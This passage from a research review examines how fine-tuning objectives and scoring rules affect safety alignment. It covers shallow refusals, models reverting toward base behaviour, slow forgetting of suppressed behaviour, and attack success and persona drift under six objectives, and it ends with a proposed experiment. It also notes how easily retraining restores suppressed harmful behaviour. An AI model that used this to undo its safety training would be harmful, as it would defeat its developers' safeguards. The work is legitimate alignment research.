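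*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's confidence instead. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts most of what follows, so there is little left to learn. The paper first proves that the softmax's derivatives shrink towards zero as the probability of one token approaches 1, then applies this result to cross-entropy and DPO. Because the first step doesn't depend on the loss, the argument should carry over to the Brier, spherical and plain-probability losses, whose slopes also stay bounded near a probability of 1.

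The scoring rule would still affect how learning is distributed across tokens. Suppose the base model gives the opening token of a refusal a probability of 0.1 and a typical later token 0.95, and each has one rival token. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is 18 times as large for the opening token as for the later one. The ratio is 34 for the Brier loss, about 40 for the spherical loss and 1.9 for plain probability.

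If the later tokens have a probability of 0.5 instead, which Lyu and colleagues already count as high for open-ended text, the Brier loss gives them a larger gradient than the opening token. So it could make refusals deeper or shallower than cross-entropy does, depending on how confident the base model is. Plain probability spreads the learning most evenly, but its gradient on the opening token is only a tenth of cross-entropy's, so the model might not learn to refuse at all in a short run.

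### Does the model pull back towards its base?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that suppressed behaviour does come back, and call this tendency *elasticity*. They saved copies of a model at several points in supervised fine-tuning and collected each copy's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even without any pull towards the base behaviour.

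Their second experiment is more persuasive. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on fewer examples of bad behaviour. The models trained on the most good examples behaved best at first but deteriorated fastest, and the decline then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

The theory behind this treats the model as a compressor of all its training data, where the much larger pretraining set outweighs the alignment set. It assumes the model learns from both sets together, whereas fine-tuning happens after pretraining. It also measures compression by code length, which is the log score, so it makes no prediction about a model fine-tuned with another rule.

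*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples. Those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are far from the training answer, do the most to return the model to its behaviour before alignment. Consistent with this, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers to a set of questions damaged its safety much less than fine-tuning it on new answers. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, and these produce small gradients.

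### Behaviour goes quickly and its traces go slowly

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most controlled evidence in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The other rules were absent from the fine-tuning data, as insults are from a polite dataset, but nothing in the data penalised them.

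The model soon stopped using the deleted rules in its own output, but it still predicted the next token well when the context used them. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, it could relearn most of the deleted rules much faster than a new model could learn them.

Tripling the learning rate made the behaviour disappear about three times as fast and the traces about nine times as fast. This is what one would expect if a steady gradient suppresses the behaviour while random noise in the updates slowly erases the traces.

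One test in this paper comes close to a change of loss. The researchers altered cross-entropy to exclude any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest, making it less than about 1/3,000 as likely as the top choice. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small positive rate, but the traces disappeared on exactly the same schedule as before.

The Brier and spherical losses also have almost no gradient on very unlikely tokens, so they should similarly leave more of the old behaviour in the output without making the traces last longer. Pulling the parameters towards their pretrained values did preserve the traces, while weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, destroyed them sooner. Neither changed how fast the model stopped using the deleted rules.

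Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but it could still recover French immediately until about step 100. In two open models for writing code, the gap between losing a behaviour and losing the ability to recover it immediately appeared only in some cases.

These experiments also show a weakness in using relearning time to measure whether a rule has been lost. Relearning time began to rise while a probe could still detect the deleted rules almost perfectly, because a more deeply suppressed rule takes longer to restore even when the model still represents it. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new model learns them within very few steps. Comparing the two times would therefore make these rules look lost from the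 start.

Lost variety also seems partly recoverable. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that prompts asking for varied answers help, especially if the model writes several answers in one reply, but the answers remain less varied than the base model's. Changing the network itself works better. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring selected layers recovers variety in three model families. Testing with prompts alone would therefore underestimate how much of the base model's variety a tuned model still contains.

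### Six objectives on the same tasks

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how fine-tuning objectives affect safety. It tests how much of a model's earlier safety training survives fine-tuning on harmless tasks, using five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

The six objectives were:

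- supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy
- DPO
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" before the prompt
- inoculation prompting
- ORPO, which adds a small preference term to cross-entropy
- cross-entropy with a KL penalty for leaving the starting model

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives hardly differed in safety, and the choice of model mattered more. The objectives differed more between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. According to the paper, models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO became much more vulnerable to attack as they got better at the task, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited the increase. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B trained with inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy at 800,000 tokens with an attack success rate of 9.3%, compared with 60.0% and 8.7% for ORPO.

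The pattern is less clear in the paper's own averages. The table gives attack success for the Llama model in per cent, averaged over five attacks and all amounts of training. The margins of error are between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
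| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

On GSM8K, attacks succeed most often against models trained with the KL penalty and second least often against those trained with plain supervised fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the KL penalty consistently moderates vulnerability. Averaging over all amounts of training can hide a difference that appears late, but it shouldn't reverse the order, because the objectives were supposed to be similar early on. The paper's main growth curve covers only one of the five attacks, which may explain part of the conflict. On the other three datasets, the differences are within the margins of error.

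*Persona drift* is a change in the character a model shows outside the task it was trained on. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured it with questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models changed little up to medium amounts of training. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all made the models agree more with statements expressing these traits, although the training data were only maths problems. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant drift at any point. Scores on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed mostly stable under every objective.

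Inoculation prompting did well on attacks at large budgets, but the model's character drifted as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, so safety under attack and stability of character are different things to measure.

Several details make it hard to say what caused the differences. DPO and ORPO were also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, unlike the other methods, so the training data differed. The pairs alone can't explain ORPO's result on GSM8K, since DPO used them too and did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of only 0.001. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift if the code did the same, though the stable questionnaire results suggest that it didn't.

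The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the prompts used to compute it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that a penalty computed on the fine-tuning data does not constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts. A penalty computed on maths problems may therefore do little to stop the model's responses to harmful requests from changing.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead computed the penalty on a small set of alignment examples. They trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop it from becoming misaligned elsewhere. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't help. Of the seven methods tested, DPO and a KL penalty on the same examples gave the best results, but models that stayed better aligned learned the task less well.

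All six objectives in *Objective Matters* are based on the log score. Three are plain cross-entropy with different prompts, DPO and ORPO use logarithms of probabilities, and the sixth uses the KL divergence, which is the divergence associated with the log score. The study is evidence that the training objective can matter for safety, but it does not test whether the scoring rule does.

### The comparison that is missing

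No published study seems to have changed only the scoring rule and then measured safety or relearning. A few come close:

- *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) swapped forward KL, reverse KL and a mixture of the two in safety training. The safety score stayed between 88.2% and 88.8%, but all three are log-based.
- *EVA* (2026) compared KL, Jensen–Shannon and cosine distance as penalties and found that KL gave the best trade-off between safety and general ability. It edits a model directly instead of fine-tuning it.
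- *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) tested a family of f-divergence objectives on safety, but its main finding there concerns mixing preference data with a learned reward.
- *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) set cross-entropy beside the probability-weighted loss and a KL-tied version, in a study of forgotten general skills.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* at least shows that the objective can affect relearning. It compared three unlearning methods that are also log-based, namely gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB suppressed the target keywords earliest, and they also came back most easily after SCRUB.

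The gradients give some idea of what such a study would find. Suppose a model chooses between a polite reply and an insulting one, which start out equally likely and whose logits move freely. A separate copy is trained towards the polite reply with each loss, all at the same learning rate and for as long as cross-entropy needs to bring the insult's probability down to 0.1%. Each copy is then retrained towards the insult with cross-entropy until that probability is back at 50%.

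| Loss used to suppress the insult | Rate left | Chance of seeing it in 100 replies | Retraining needed (cross-entropy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| Plain probability | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| Brier | 1.1% | 68% | 0.69 |
| Spherical | 2.2% | 89% | 0.60 |

The Brier loss leaves the insult 11 times as common, yet bringing it back takes only about 30% less retraining. Cross-entropy gives unlikely targets a strong gradient, so the retraining time grows only with the logarithm of the insult's rarity. For every loss in the table, restoring the insult takes less than a hundredth of the time it took to suppress it. The choice of loss should therefore greatly affect how often a suppressed behaviour appears in samples, but only slightly affect how quickly retraining restores it.

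Real networks may lose a suppressed skill more easily, because many behaviours share the same parameters, but a little continued practice can preserve it. In the chess experiments, some models kept 3% of their in-check examples and others kept none. When the missing examples returned, the models that had kept 3% needed a quarter as much training to master the skill. If the small rate left by the Brier loss had a similar effect, the insult would be easier to restore than the table suggests.

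The effect of the loss also depends on the stage of training. In safety training, the model often starts out giving refusals a low probability and the harmful behaviour a high one, so a Brier or plain-probability loss would protect the harmful behaviour. If developers later fine-tune the finished assistant on some harmless task, the model is already confident in its refusals, and the same loss would protect them from the high-gradient examples that seem to push models back towards their base behaviour. This protects only against accidental changes, because anyone who wants to bring the harmful behaviour back and has access to the parameters can retrain with cross-entropy.

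Protecting a model's habits, good or bad, may also stop it from learning what it should. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* describes a mild form of this, in which leaving out tokens that the model confidently rejects reduces forgetting but also discards useful training signal.

The missing experiment could use the grammar model of Luo and colleagues, which has only 12.6 million parameters and whose deleted rules are easy to count. One could fine-tune copies of it with cross-entropy, Brier, spherical and plain-probability losses, tune the learning rate separately for each, and stop when all the copies are equally good at the permitted rules. One could then compare how often the deleted rules appear, how much retraining with cross-entropy restores them, and what a probe can still detect. A second experiment on a language model should track a harmful habit and a useful skill that are both absent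 from the fine-tuning data, since a loss that preserves one would be expected to preserve the other.
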